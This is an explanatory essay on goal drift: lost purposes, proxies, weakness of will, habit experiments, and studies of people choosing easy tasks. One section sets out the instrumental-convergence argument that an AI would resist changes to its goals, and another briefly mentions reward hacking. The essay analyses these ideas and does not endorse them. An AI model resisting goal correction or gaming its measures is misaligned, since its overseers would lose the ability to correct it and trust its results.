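# How Agents Drift from Their Goals to Easier, Measurable Tasks, and How to Check for It

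## What does it mean to drift from a goal to an easier task?

People and organisations often start with one goal and end up working on something easier to finish or count. Several fields have a term for this. Sociologists speak of goal displacement when an organisation's rules or methods become its ends. Accounting researchers speak of surrogation when managers act as if a measure were the thing it was meant to represent. Writers in the rationalist community, which formed around the online forum LessWrong, call an activity a lost purpose when it continues but no longer serves the aim that justified it. AI researchers use the broadest term, goal drift, for when an agent's behaviour moves away from its original goal over time in any way.

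A woman was building a startup, and a friend who liked coaching would sometimes ask her for the three most important things she could do that day. She always came back with a list, but when the friend checked a few days later, she talked with some excitement about all the other things she had been doing. Eventually the friend asked her about it, and she admitted that she picked tasks that seemed easier because they felt like progress. In an hour she could finish four fifteen-minute tasks or one important task, so the only advantage of the small tasks was that she finished more of them.

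### Goals, sub-tasks and proxies

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it expects it to help reach another goal. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the difference with a man whose sister has pneumonia. He wants to save her life, and he wants to give her penicillin. English uses "want" for both, but he wants to give her penicillin only because he believes it will help save her. If he thought it would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her.

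An event's instrumental value therefore depends on what the event is expected to lead to. LessWrong's *terminal vs instrumental*, a short reference entry, points out that adding up the instrumental values of a series of events gives no meaningful total, because the same value may be counted more than once. Finding the car keys, opening the car and driving to the shop are each worth something if they lead to chocolate, but together they are worth only the chocolate. The founder who tallies finished tasks makes roughly this mistake, by giving each task a value of its own regardless of what it does for the company.

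A sub-task is work an agent does as one step toward a larger goal. A proxy is anything the agent pursues or measures in place of the goal because it is easier to do or observe. In the founder's case, the successful company is the goal, the three important items are sub-tasks, and the number of finished items is a proxy for progress.

A successful company is probably not her terminal goal, since she presumably wants it for money, independence or something else. Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, a reference entry on a forum for AI safety research, says that some values are terminal only relative to the goals beneath them, and that nobody knows whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones. The relative sense is enough for talking about drift, because we only need to know which aim justified the work and whether the work still serves it.

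### The argument of *Lost Purposes*

The phrase "lost purpose" comes from another of Yudkowsky's essays, *Lost Purposes* (2007), which uses a shopping trip to show how the steps of a plan normally depend on its purpose. You want chocolate, so you plan to drive to a supermarket that has it, which means getting into the car, which means opening the door with your keys. If the supermarket turns out to have no chocolate, you don't stand in the car park opening and slamming the door because it "still needs opening", since opening it was only useful for getting chocolate. Yudkowsky thinks a single human mind keeps track of this dependence well, even with a dozen events between a step and its goal.

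Organisations assign the steps in the chain to different people. For example, one person is paid each time a car door opens, because the organisation can measure door openings. That person has no reason to care whether the driver reaches the supermarket, or whether the person the food is for is happy or starving. Each person may be acting sensibly, but their combined behaviour would look insane if it came from one person.

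Yudkowsky's best-known examples are two Soviet shoe factories. One beat its quota by making large numbers of tiny shoes, and the other reported cut but unassembled leather as shoes. Their superiors did not look too closely because they also wanted to report beating their quotas. Yudkowsky tells these stories as common knowledge and gives no source, so they are useful illustrations of the mechanism but weak evidence for it. He sees the same mechanism in American schooling, where preparation for mandatory tests crowds out science, and in medical research, where scientists must meet a journal's statistical threshold to publish and would only spend more money and publish fewer papers if they held themselves to a stricter one.

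From these cases he argues that, in general, every link between an action and its consequence adds another point where the result can depart from what was intended. Each link can lose information, incentive or both. The door-opener may not know that the chocolate has run out, or he may know and keep opening doors because the fee is the same.

Yudkowsky gives no numbers, but for illustration, if each link independently had a 90% chance of preserving the purpose, a chain of ten links would preserve it about 35% of the time. But the links are independent only if nobody checks the whole chain. In the companion essay on terminal values, the shopper hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate, puts the keys back and orders a pizza. The shopper can drop every step at once because the person carrying out the steps is also the one who wants the chocolate.

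Two readers of *Lost Purposes* raised objections. The economist Robin Hanson accepted the general point but warned against concluding too quickly that an organisation has lost its purpose, since it may have had a different one all along. He suggested that schools, for example, may exist to sort students rather than to teach them. The other reader, a programmer, replied that some loss is normal when people delegate. A first attempt to tell a computer what to do always produces bugs, and testing never removes all of them, but people still write software because computers are so much faster than they are. Large organisations might likewise waste a good deal and still be worthwhile overall.

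I think both objections limit what one can infer from a strange-looking practice.

 

The founder's case is cleaner than most, because she named the aim and the important tasks herself.

### Three forms of drift

The word "drift" covers at least three different things. The founder is an example of one of them, *doing the easier task*. Her small jobs may well have needed doing at some point, but they counted as drift because they took the hours that the important tasks needed. Lionhearted (2010), in the LessWrong post *A "Failure to Evaluate Return-on-Time" Fallacy*, gives a purer example, an imaginary man who wants only to be a great comedian and trains by watching re-runs of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*. He may learn a little from them, but he would learn far more by writing jokes or going to an open mic night.

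The easier task can be merely trying to reach the goal. In *Trying to Try* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that building a successful startup is very hard, while trying to build one is much easier. A person can slide from the first aim to the second without changing how they describe their work, and almost any effort will then satisfy them. For example, someone who wants only to *try* to make a million dollars can do so by buying a lottery ticket.

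*Serving the measure* means raising the score without advancing the aim, as the shoe factories did. In a modern example from Alignment Forum's *subgoal stomp*, a software manager pays a bonus for finding and fixing bugs, and testers and developers then cooperate to generate as many easy bugs as possible. The workers are knowingly doing what the manager pays for, but the firm has drifted from its aim of good software. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

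The founder's tally is also a measure, so her case overlaps with this one. But she invented the tally herself and nobody paid her for it, so her drift is harder to blame on a badly designed bonus.

The remaining form is *continuing a sub-task after its reason has gone*. The same Alignment Forum entry describes a person who sets out to get rich in order to live better, but after years of effort cares only about money and takes little pleasure in what it can buy. *An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal distinction is confused*, a short online note, compares sub-goals to the staff of a growing company. The company usually fires people who stop helping, but some are hard to remove, and in time the employees can collectively push the leaders around. The sub-task may be harder than the goal, as earning money is often harder than enjoying it, but it is easy to carry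 on without asking again what the sub-task was for.

### Weakness of will and changes of mind

Weakness of will is related to drift and looks like it from the outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes it as free, intentional action against one's own better judgment. By the standard definition, which the philosopher Donald Davidson gave in 1970, an agent shows weakness of will when he does something intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to him, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. For example, a person who stays on the couch in front of the television, knowing that it is time to grade papers, meets all three conditions.

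The founder met two of Davidson's conditions for weakness of will, since she did the small tasks on purpose and believed the important ones were open to her. It is doubtful that she met the last, which is that she still judged the important tasks better while doing the small ones. She had ranked the important tasks highest when her friend asked, but she later reported the small ones excitedly, as achievements, and people rarely boast of having given in to temptation. It seems more likely that her sense of what counted as progress had shifted while she worked. If so, asking her mid-task whether she was doing what mattered most would help distinguish drift from weakness of will. A weak-willed person would already know that she wasn't and carry on anyway, whereas a drifting person would believe the work was going well or have to stop and think.

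The line is less sharp on a rival account. The philosopher Richard Holton defines weakness of will as a failure to stick with one's resolutions when one should, according to a review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A resolution is an intention formed to defeat contrary inclinations, and a weak-willed person unreasonably revises it in response to those inclinations. If the founder's list was a resolution against busywork, and the pull of busywork made her revise it, Holton would call her weak-willed whatever she believed at the time. If she stopped consulting the list without revising it, his definition fits her less well.

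Holton's account is more useful for the other neighbour, a considered change of goal. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* reports his view that revising an intention is weakness only when one should not have revised it. Calling someone weak-willed is then partly a judgment about their reasons, whereas the traditional account needs only a description of what they did and believed. A founder who learns that nobody wants her product, and drops all three tasks to look for another product, has not drifted, because she has gone back to her aim and found a reason to act differently. It is harder to judge cases in which a person switches for convenience and supplies a reason afterwards to excuse it.

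### Do individuals drift, or mainly organisations?

The writers who made the idea popular disagree on this point. Yudkowsky writes in both of his 2007 essays, "I rarely notice people losing track of plans they devised themselves." He makes an exception for skills that people learn from others. A swordsman who has learned when to parry, but not why, may fail to see when the usual method will not work. But Yudkowsky mostly attributes the problem to long chains of people with different incentives.

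Anna Salamon (2010), in *Humans are not automatically strategic*, takes nearly the opposite view. Replying to Lionhearted's puzzle about the comedian, she asks why a randomly chosen eight-year-old will fail a calculus test. Most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones, so there is no need to suppose that the child fears success. She thinks people fail at their goals for the same reason. Most courses of action are extremely ineffective, and neither evolution nor culture has pushed people strongly enough toward the few that would work.

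Salamon grants that people have goals in a limited sense. They tell themselves and others stories about their aims, look for activities that fit the role, and sometimes feel glad or disappointed at the outcome. An aspiring comedian can feel that watching cartoons is a way of pursuing the goal, simply because it is related to comedy. But people do not automatically ask what they are trying to achieve, work out how they would know if they had achieved it, and test different ways of getting there. "Instead, we mostly just do things," she writes. For example, some people go through long training programmes "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries, and others type with two fingers for hours every day without ever trying a typing tutor.

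Salamon also suggests why knowing better does not help much. The verbal part of the mind can follow an abstract argument, but other systems also influence behaviour, and following the argument does not change them. She knows that she is safe on the glass floor of a tall building, but that knowledge alone does not retrain whatever makes her hesitate.

Later examples tend to support her view. *Trying to Try*, which Yudkowsky wrote a year after *Lost Purposes*, is about individuals who swap a hard aim for an easy one in their own heads, without any bureaucracy. *What's my goal?* (2025), a LessWrong post, describes someone who fiddles at random with a puzzle game without looking at the exit, argues to score points when the aim was to change the other person's mind, and spends days developing the first idea for a work proposal when the boss had asked for a range of pitches.

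Organisations sometimes correct themselves quickly. Lionhearted recalls a talk about the software company Omniture, which had 60 people selling to consumers and two selling to businesses. Its founder, Josh James, noticed that 90% of revenue came from the business side and moved 58 people to that side.

All of this evidence is anecdotal, and much of it comes from people who were already looking for the pattern. Another possible explanation for many of the cases is that the person never had the goal they announced, and so did not drift from it. One reader of Lionhearted's post, for example, thought it far more likely that the comedian simply wanted to watch television and called it training.

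Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of examples. Yudkowsky's shopper has a concrete aim and will see an empty shelf within the hour, while Salamon's comedian has a vague aim and may not learn for years that he is getting nowhere. To drift, the shopper would have to continue a sub-task after the reason for it was gone. People may well be good at avoiding that on short errands but still be bad at choosing the important task over the easy one.

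To settle whether the organisation causes this drift, we would want to observe people who work alone on goals they chose themselves and who aren't paid by the item. If they still choose whatever is quickest to finish, long chains of command can't be the whole explanation. If they mostly don't, Yudkowsky was right to look first at the organisation.

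## Would a perfectly rational agent ever lose its purpose?

When Yudkowsky's shopper learns that the chocolate is gone, every step of the plan becomes pointless at once. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* contains a small mathematical model of an agent that always works this way. Comparing real agents with this model helps show where they go wrong.

### An agent that values only outcomes

The model consists of a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function and a conditional probability function. The utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, and the conditional probability function gives the chance of each outcome if the agent takes a given action. In the penicillin example, the brother either gives his sister the drug or doesn't, and she either lives (utility 1) or dies (utility 0). Her chance of living is 0.9 with the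 drug and 0.3 without it.

To score an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given that action, and adds up the results:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

This sum is the action's expected utility. Giving penicillin scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3, so the agent gives the penicillin.

Only outcomes have utility, and only actions have expected utility. Yudkowsky compares utility and expected utility to two data types in a programming language that never converts one into the other. Penicillin, for example, doesn't appear in the utility function, so new beliefs about the drug change only the probabilities.

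The shopping trip works the same way. Suppose chocolate is worth 10 to you, the shop has it with probability 0.8, and the trip uses time and petrol worth 3 to you whether or not you find any. Staying at home is worth 0. Going is worth 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5, so opening the car door to set off is also worth 5. If you then hear that the shop has sold out, the probability drops to 0 and opening the door to set off is worth 0 × 10 − 3 = −3. Opening it was worth 5 only because the trip was likely to end with chocolate, so you no longer have a reason to do it.

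An ideal agent also ignores effort it has already spent. At the start, the trip is worth making if the chance of chocolate is above 0.3. If you begin to have doubts after spending 2 of the 3 units of effort, only 1 remains, so the trip is worth finishing if the chance is above 0.1. A rational agent will therefore sometimes finish a plan it would no longer start from scratch, which an observer could mistake for drift.

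Suppose the founder's important task takes an hour and has a 50% chance of adding 10 to the company's prospects, while four small tasks fill the same hour and add 0.5 each. The important task has an expected value of 5 and the small tasks add 2 in total, so a perfectly rational founder would choose the important task. The number of tasks she finishes would matter only if she wanted finished tasks for their own sake.

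The ideal agent can still waste a trip. If the shop sold out an hour ago and you haven't heard, you will drive there and the drive will serve no purpose. Your reasoning was sound, but your information was out of date. Phoning first to find out whether the shop has chocolate would raise the value of the plan from 5 to 0.8 × (10 − 3) = 5.6, because you would stay at home if it had none. The call is therefore worth making if it subtracts less than 0.6 from that value.

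### Why real agents store values

Yudkowsky warns that the model is not a practical way to compute decisions. It treats a plan with many steps as one large action, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten possible actions at each of six steps, the agent would have to score a million plans.

Sub-tasks are still useful as a shortcut. If being in the car usually leads to reaching the shop, however you got in, you can aim for the car first and work out the details separately. Being in the car then has a value you can reuse, which Yudkowsky calls a cached value. He adds that you must sometimes discard it and compute the real one. For example, getting into the car is normally a good step toward buying chocolate, but you wouldn't tear off the door with a steam shovel to do it.

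The neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain uses both methods. In their model, a planning system searches forward through what the animal knows about which events lead to which, while a habit system looks up a stored value for each action in each situation. The planning system can use new information immediately, but a long search takes effort and adds error. Looking up a stored value takes little effort, but the value changes only through further experience of the action. Each system also tracks the uncertainty of its own estimates, and the more certain one controls behaviour. That tends to be the planning system early on, because it makes better use of a little experience, and the habit system after long practice in a stable environment. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) gives the example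 of learning to drive, where a beginner plans each manoeuvre and an experienced driver changes gear automatically.

A simple rule for updating a stored value shows how this can produce drift. After each trip, the agent moves the stored value some fraction of the way toward the latest result:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (result − old value)

The fraction 0.1 is only illustrative. Suppose the stored value of setting off for the shop is 5 and the shop closes for good, so that every trip now yields −3. The first wasted trip lowers the stored value to 4.2. An agent that relied only on this value would make ten wasted trips before it fell below zero, even if the agent had heard about the closure before the first trip. A planner with the same goal and the same news would make none.

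The agent that makes the ten trips still wants chocolate exactly as much as before, but it has continued a sub-task after the reason for it was gone. Storing the value wasn't foolish, because for years it saved the agent from repeating a calculation that always gave the same answer.

### Do animals and people act on stored values?

Psychologists can test for stored values by doing roughly what the radio did to the shopper. They train an animal to act for a reward, make the reward unattractive, and see whether the animal keeps acting. The method is called outcome devaluation, and Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the standard version with rats.

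*Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Adams then paired the food with lithium chloride, a drug that causes nausea, until the rats had an aversion to the food. When the rats returned to the lever, they could still press it but received no food. Withholding the food is essential, because a rat that received it after each press could learn from the new presses that pressing had bad results. When no food is delivered, a rat will press less only if it connects the lever with the food and the food with feeling sick.

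*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports that after moderate training, rats pressed less for devalued food than for food they still liked, but after extensive training they kept pressing for the devalued food. The 2005 model predicts this behavior in overtrained rats.

Evidence for the same change in people is much weaker. People do respond to devaluation after short training. In an experiment by Valentin and colleagues, described in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, people who had eaten their fill of one food did less of the action that had earned it. It is harder to show that practice removes this flexibility.

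In a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, people lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys for M&Ms or Fritos, each signalled by a different abstract image. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three days. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it, and went back to the keys with no rewards on offer. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they were full of, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

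De Wit's team tried to produce the same effect five times between 2011 and 2016, including two close replications of Tricomi's experiment. In the table, a Bayes factor above 1 means the results are more likely if extra training makes no difference to how people respond to devaluation, and a factor below 1 means they are more likely if it does.

| Experiment | People | Task | How the reward or threat lost its force | Training compared | Bayes factor |
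|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | Press a pedal to avoid a shock | Experimenters disconnected one electrode | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| 1B | 72 | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | Experimenters removed one earpiece | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
| 2 | 43 | Press keys for coins | A "stock market crash" made some coins worthless | 32 or 160 trials per signal | 4.04 |
| 3A | 64 | Press keys for snacks | Participants ate their fill of one snack | One day or three (about 1,900 or 8,600 presses) | 3.96 |
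| 3B | 51 | Press keys for snacks | Participants ate their fill of one snack | One day or three (about 2,100 or 11,400 presses) | 3.71 |

None of the experiments showed the expected loss of flexibility. In the first experiment, people pressed 74% less for the disconnected shock but only 2% less for the live one, and longer training did not significantly change this pattern. The second experiment is the most ambiguous. Its Bayes factor slightly favours a training effect, but the group with the most training did not differ from the group with the least. Bayes factors near 4 against a training effect count as moderate evidence that extra training had no effect.

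Experiment 3B added a test under time pressure, which should favour habits. Participants saw each image 27 times, for less than a second each time. On average, they pressed 22 times for the snack they still wanted and fewer than three times for the other. The three-day group was more likely to report pressing "without having to consciously remember to", but was just as able to stop.

These failures don't show that people lack stored values. In every experiment, some participants kept responding for devalued outcomes, especially in the last two. De Wit and colleagues accept that much longer training might have worked. They also suggest that healthy people form habits in these tasks but can easily override them. The noise and stress of Tricomi's scanner may have made habits harder to override.

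A difference in the instructions may also matter. Tricomi's team told participants only on the first day that they needn't keep pressing for a snack they no longer wanted. The one-day group took the final test that same day, while the three-day group took it two days later. De Wit's team repeated the instruction every day and suspects that the difference is minor. If it isn't, the original result may have depended less on the number of presses than on how recently participants had heard that they could stop.

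Later research has left the question open. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports inducing habits with a mobile app game that people played in daily life. Longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation, but the most engaged players, who got the most practice and rewards, were more likely to stay flexible. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that another standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, was no better at revealing habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that some apparent habits come from incomplete devaluation, in which a person still partly wants the M&Ms and so has a reason to press for them.

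The division into a planner and a store of values also only partly fits the human data. De Wit's team cites two studies in which people who planned more on a separate task adjusted better to devaluation, as the 2005 model suggests. How much people relied on stored values in that task did not predict how well they adjusted. In the app study, an exploratory analysis unexpectedly found that reliance on stored values was associated with flexible behaviour, while planning was associated with neither flexibility nor habit.

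The most important feature of these experiments for drift is probably how obvious the change was. Participants watched someone unplug the electrode, or ate M&Ms until they were sick of them. People seem good at dropping a sub-task when the change is that obvious, which supports Yudkowsky's remark that he rarely sees people lose track of their own plans. But no one told the founder that her small tasks had stopped mattering. A field experiment that de Wit's team describes is closer to everyday life. Cinema-goers with a strong popcorn habit tended to eat stale popcorn in a cinema, but the habit made no such difference in a meeting room.

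### Would a rational agent protect its goals?

So far the agent has kept the same utility function throughout. If that function could change, even an agent that always recomputed might end up working toward something else. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to prevent this, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its best-known form. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has a reason now to stop them from changing. (Bostrom's "final goals" are terminal goals.)

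Suppose someone offers the shopper a pill that replaces all desire for chocolate with a desire to open car doors. The shopper has to decide before taking it, and so scores both futures by how much chocolate they contain. Refusing leads to the trip, worth 5, while taking the pill leads to an afternoon of opening car doors in the driveway, worth 0. The afternoon would satisfy the shopper after the pill, but that satisfaction adds nothing to the present score. The shopper should refuse unless the pill comes with something worth more than 5.

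*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) applies the same reasoning to an AI that has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. The AI can judge the switch only by which goal would lead to more paperclips, and that is almost always the goal it already has.

There are exceptions. In the same paper, a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt the new goal. If refusing would cost more paperclips than obeying, the paperclip maker should obey. Bostrom lists four kinds of exception:

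- An agent may gain from showing others that its goals have changed. For example, partners may trust it more if it comes to value keeping its promises for their own sake.
- Other agents may care what its goals are, and reward or punish it accordingly.
- It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of its utility function may cost more to store than it is ever likely to be worth.

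In each case the agent changes a goal because the change serves its existing goals. It has not lost its purpose in the founder's sense, though it may end up with a different one.

Bostrom limits the argument to final goals, and says that an intelligent agent will routinely change its sub-goals as it learns more. A rational agent should therefore keep its final goal of getting chocolate and readily give up the sub-goal of opening the car door. A person who has lost their purpose does the reverse, and still tries to open the door after forgetting about the chocolate.

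Bostrom also notes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are. For example, a couple may decide to have a child, expecting to come to value the child in a way they don't yet. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* supports the general argument more formally, using decision theory to find that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased toward preserving them. This bias doesn't guarantee that the agent will preserve its desires, and Bostrom's exceptions show why we shouldn't expect a guarantee.

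### The timing objection

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom rely only on means-rationality. According to the paper, an agent does not violate means-rationality by dropping a goal. Before the change, it has not yet failed to take a required means to that goal, and afterwards it no longer has the goal.

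In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She abandons the goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She has failed to do what the old goal required, but by then it was no longer her goal.

The way philosophers usually state the rule about means and ends gives the objection some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains that, on one common reading, a person who has an end but doesn't intend the necessary means can put things right by intending the means, dropping the end, or no longer believing that the means is necessary. Critics reply that these options don't seem equally rational. A student who can't face revising would become consistent by deciding that exams don't require revision, but few people would call that reasonable.

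In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic tested the paper's argument with a different case. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic argues that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is refusing a necessary means to it.

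*An alternative norm of intention consistency* sets out a more exact version of the rule, from the philosopher John Broome, that helps to decide between them. Roughly, if you intend an end at some moment, and believe that it won't come about unless you intend a certain means, then you must intend that means at the same moment. On the first day Marian intends a blue wall and believes that she won't get one unless she chooses to press the button. If she doesn't intend to press it, she breaks Broome's rule that day, whatever she wants on the next. But if Ronya drops her goal at once, she may never both have the goal and refuse the means. The objection therefore seems to work for a goal dropped at once, but not for one the agent knowingly allows to lapse.

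Southan and colleagues anticipate Marian's case and make an exception for it. They accept that an agent normally shouldn't arrange to lack the means it will need, but say this doesn't apply when the means is the goal itself, since any failure will come after the goal is gone. The critic answers that refusing the means is what makes the agent irrational, whether or not it later fails. Broome's requirement supports the critic here, because it concerns only what a person intends and believes at one time.

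Another commenter put the dispute in terms of utility functions. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips now, but one of them also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. An agent that looks only one step ahead will be indifferent between them. An agent that counts paperclips over its whole life will reject the change, since it would make no more paperclips afterwards. Its score for a future is the sum, over all times t, of

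U_now(state at t)

where U_now is the utility function it has at the moment of choosing. A different agent might score each moment by the utility function it will have by then, which gives the sum of

U_t(state at t)

Another commenter pointed out that this agent would want to give itself very easy goals as soon as it could. The agent resembles the person in Yudkowsky's *Trying to Try* whose goal changes from building a company to trying to build one, although that person doesn't plan the change.

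Southan replied that the argument assumes no particular utility function and makes no prediction about what agents will do. He granted that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and claimed only that dropping it isn't irrational. This narrows the disagreement a good deal, since Bostrom claims only that agents have a reason to keep their goals. For an agent that maximises expected utility by its present goals, that reason is decisive unless something outweighs it. If rationality requires only that an agent's intentions fit together at each moment, Ronya has not been irrational.

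A third commenter thought that the paper had separated goals from desires. Someone who tells a boss that finishing a report is a goal, but doesn't care whether it gets finished, hardly has that goal. Most of us would expect an agent that cares about an outcome to resist losing that concern, much as Gandhi would presumably refuse a pill that made him want to kill. Southan answered that Omohundro and Bostrom meant their thesis to cover any rational agent, including one whose goals involve no human kind of caring. That fairly limits how widely their argument applies, but it offers little reassurance to someone who cares about an aim and may lose sight of it.

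Both sides also discuss deliberate changes of goal. Southan said the paper does not concern accidental ones, and the argument for protecting goals gives an agent a reason to resist only the changes it can foresee. The founder never decided to stop caring about her company, so neither argument quite fits her case.

Andreou (2023) discusses a view that may fit the founder better, the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment within it. If he is right, the timing objection has another weakness, because failing to find a bad moment would not show that the agent had been rational over the whole period. Each of the founder's small tasks took fifteen minutes and probably did some good, so it would be hard to say which one was a mistake. But after several days of them, she still hadn't done the important tasks.

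## Why do people choose what is easy to finish or easy to count?

The founder's small tasks were attractive because they were quick to finish and easy to count. Psychologists and economists have studied the appeal of quick tasks, mostly by watching which of two tasks people do first. Accounting researchers have studied the appeal of countable tasks by giving people a number that represents a larger aim and seeing whether they forget the aim.

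### Deadlines that don't matter

Some people will choose a task with a smaller reward because its offer expires sooner. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) reports five experiments on this. In one, volunteers chose between two tasks that differed only in their reward, which was three Hershey's Kisses for one and five for the other. According to the Press Herald, almost everyone took the five. A second group had the same choice, except that the offer of three chocolates expired after 10 minutes and the offer of five after 24 hours. In that group, 31% chose the three.

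*Mere Urgency Effect*, from the marketing newsletter Why We Buy, gives the figure without deadlines as 13.3%. If that is right, the deadline changed the choice of about 18 in every 100 people.

There are often good reasons to do urgent things first. Important tasks tend to be harder and further from completion, while urgent ones may bring rewards sooner and more certainly. People may also plan to do the important task later. Zhu's team designed the experiments to rule these reasons out. The job took only three minutes, so nobody risked missing even the 10-minute deadline (Government Executive, 2018). When the team replaced chocolates with money, some people still chose an "urgent" task that paid a $20 gift card over one that paid $25.

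Medical Xpress (2018) reports that people paid attention to deadlines instead of payoffs, and that the effect was stronger in people who felt busy. That may be why the effect matters at work, where busy people see deadlines all day, many of them arbitrary.

About two-thirds of the people who saw the deadlines still took the larger reward. Those who took the smaller one made a clear mistake, since they did the same work for less. All of these results come from the original team.

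### Doctors who take the easier patient

A hospital emergency department is a more realistic test, because the choices have consequences and a computer records when each one is made. *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2017) analysed two years of records from a busy hospital on the American East Coast, covering more than 90,000 patient visits. A triage nurse graded how serious each case was, and doctors picked their next patient from a shared queue. From the records, the researchers could reconstruct who was waiting at each moment and how many patients each doctor already had.

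Doctors looked after 4.3 patients at a time on average. Each additional patient raised the odds that the doctor would pick an easy case next by 18%. For example, if a doctor would normally pick an easy case 20% of the time, one extra patient would raise that to about 23%, and four would raise it to about 33%.

The estimates imply that, at an average workload, easy patients left in roughly half the time that difficult patients took. The gap shrank as doctors got busier and would have disappeared at about 14 patients per doctor, far more than they usually had.

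Doctors can also defend the habit, because treating the shortest case first minimises the average time until patients leave. Suppose one patient needs an hour and another needs four. If the doctor starts with the short case, the patients leave after one hour and five hours, an average of three. In the other order, they leave after four hours and five, an average of 4.5. Taking the easy patient first may therefore serve the patients well, at least if the other one can safely wait.

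KC and colleagues tested whether the habit did harm in the long run by splitting the doctors into two halves according to how strongly they turned to easy patients when busy. The half with the stronger habit took 5.6% longer per patient, after adjusting for how difficult the patients were. These doctors also earned the hospital about 6% less per patient, measured in the units that Medicare and other payers use to set fees. The researchers suggest that doctors who avoid difficult cases learn less from their work.

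However, this comparison is between different doctors, whose habits were not randomly assigned. Doctors who are slow for some other reason may prefer easy patients when the department fills up. *Task Selection and Workload*, a 2020 paper using six years of data, reports a similar pattern. Doctors who chose easier work seemed to get through more patients per shift, but they did worse once the analysis accounted for the complexity of the work. Choosing easier tasks was also associated with less improvement in speed over time.

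KC and colleagues then ran a laboratory study to find out why people do this. They had 232 people copy out a page of text in three minutes, and half of them also had to count certain words in a song. Everyone then chose between a "difficult" and an "easy" version of a word puzzle. Of those who had to count words, 14% chose the difficult version, compared with 39% of the others.

The working paper attributes this to the good feeling people get from completing a task, and finds no evidence that a sense of progress was responsible. The published version instead gives fatigue and a sense of progress as the causes. The working paper's explanation also fits its data poorly. The researchers expected the busier group to feel they had accomplished more, but that group reported less progress and less satisfaction than the others.

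Another reason to give the laboratory study little weight is that Harvard University concluded that Francesca Gino, the co-author who ran it, had committed research misconduct in other papers. Gino denies this. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report where their data came from, the other three researchers state that they never had the raw data for the laboratory study, and that Gino did not collect, analyse or review the hospital data. The hospital finding therefore doesn't depend on Gino's work, but the reason for the doctors' behaviour remains unclear.

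KC and colleagues cite similar behaviour elsewhere. Radiologists who rearrange their queue often move the shortest job to the front, and they become slower overall, probably because looking for the short job takes time. People with several debts may pay off a small one instead of reducing a larger one with a higher interest rate. Suppose you have $1,000 to spare and owe $1,000 at 3% and $10,000 at 15%. Putting the money toward the large debt saves $150 in the first year. Clearing the small one saves only $30, but it leaves you with one debt instead of two.

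Rusou, Amar and Ayal (2020), in *The psychology of task management*, call this pattern the "smaller tasks trap". By their standard, the task with the best ratio of benefit to cost should come first. That is often a small task, so the pattern is a trap only when a person keeps choosing small tasks after a larger one has become the better use of the time.

### When a finished step feels like enough

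Finishing part of the work can also make people less motivated to do the rest. In four studies, Fishbach and Dhar (*Goals as Excuses or Guides*, 2005) found that people who felt they had made progress toward one goal became more willing to pursue others that conflicted with it. For example, someone who has worked hard all week might feel entitled to a weekend that undoes some of the benefit.

In 2006 they and Ying Zhang showed that the effect depends on what people focus on. People who thought about the step they had just completed tended to treat it as a substitute for further steps and did less, while those who thought about the overall goal tended to see the same success as a sign of their commitment and did more. The founder seems to have been thinking about the steps. On this account, each finished task would have made the important ones feel a little less pressing, even if it did nothing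 to complete them.

### Why the important task waits until tomorrow

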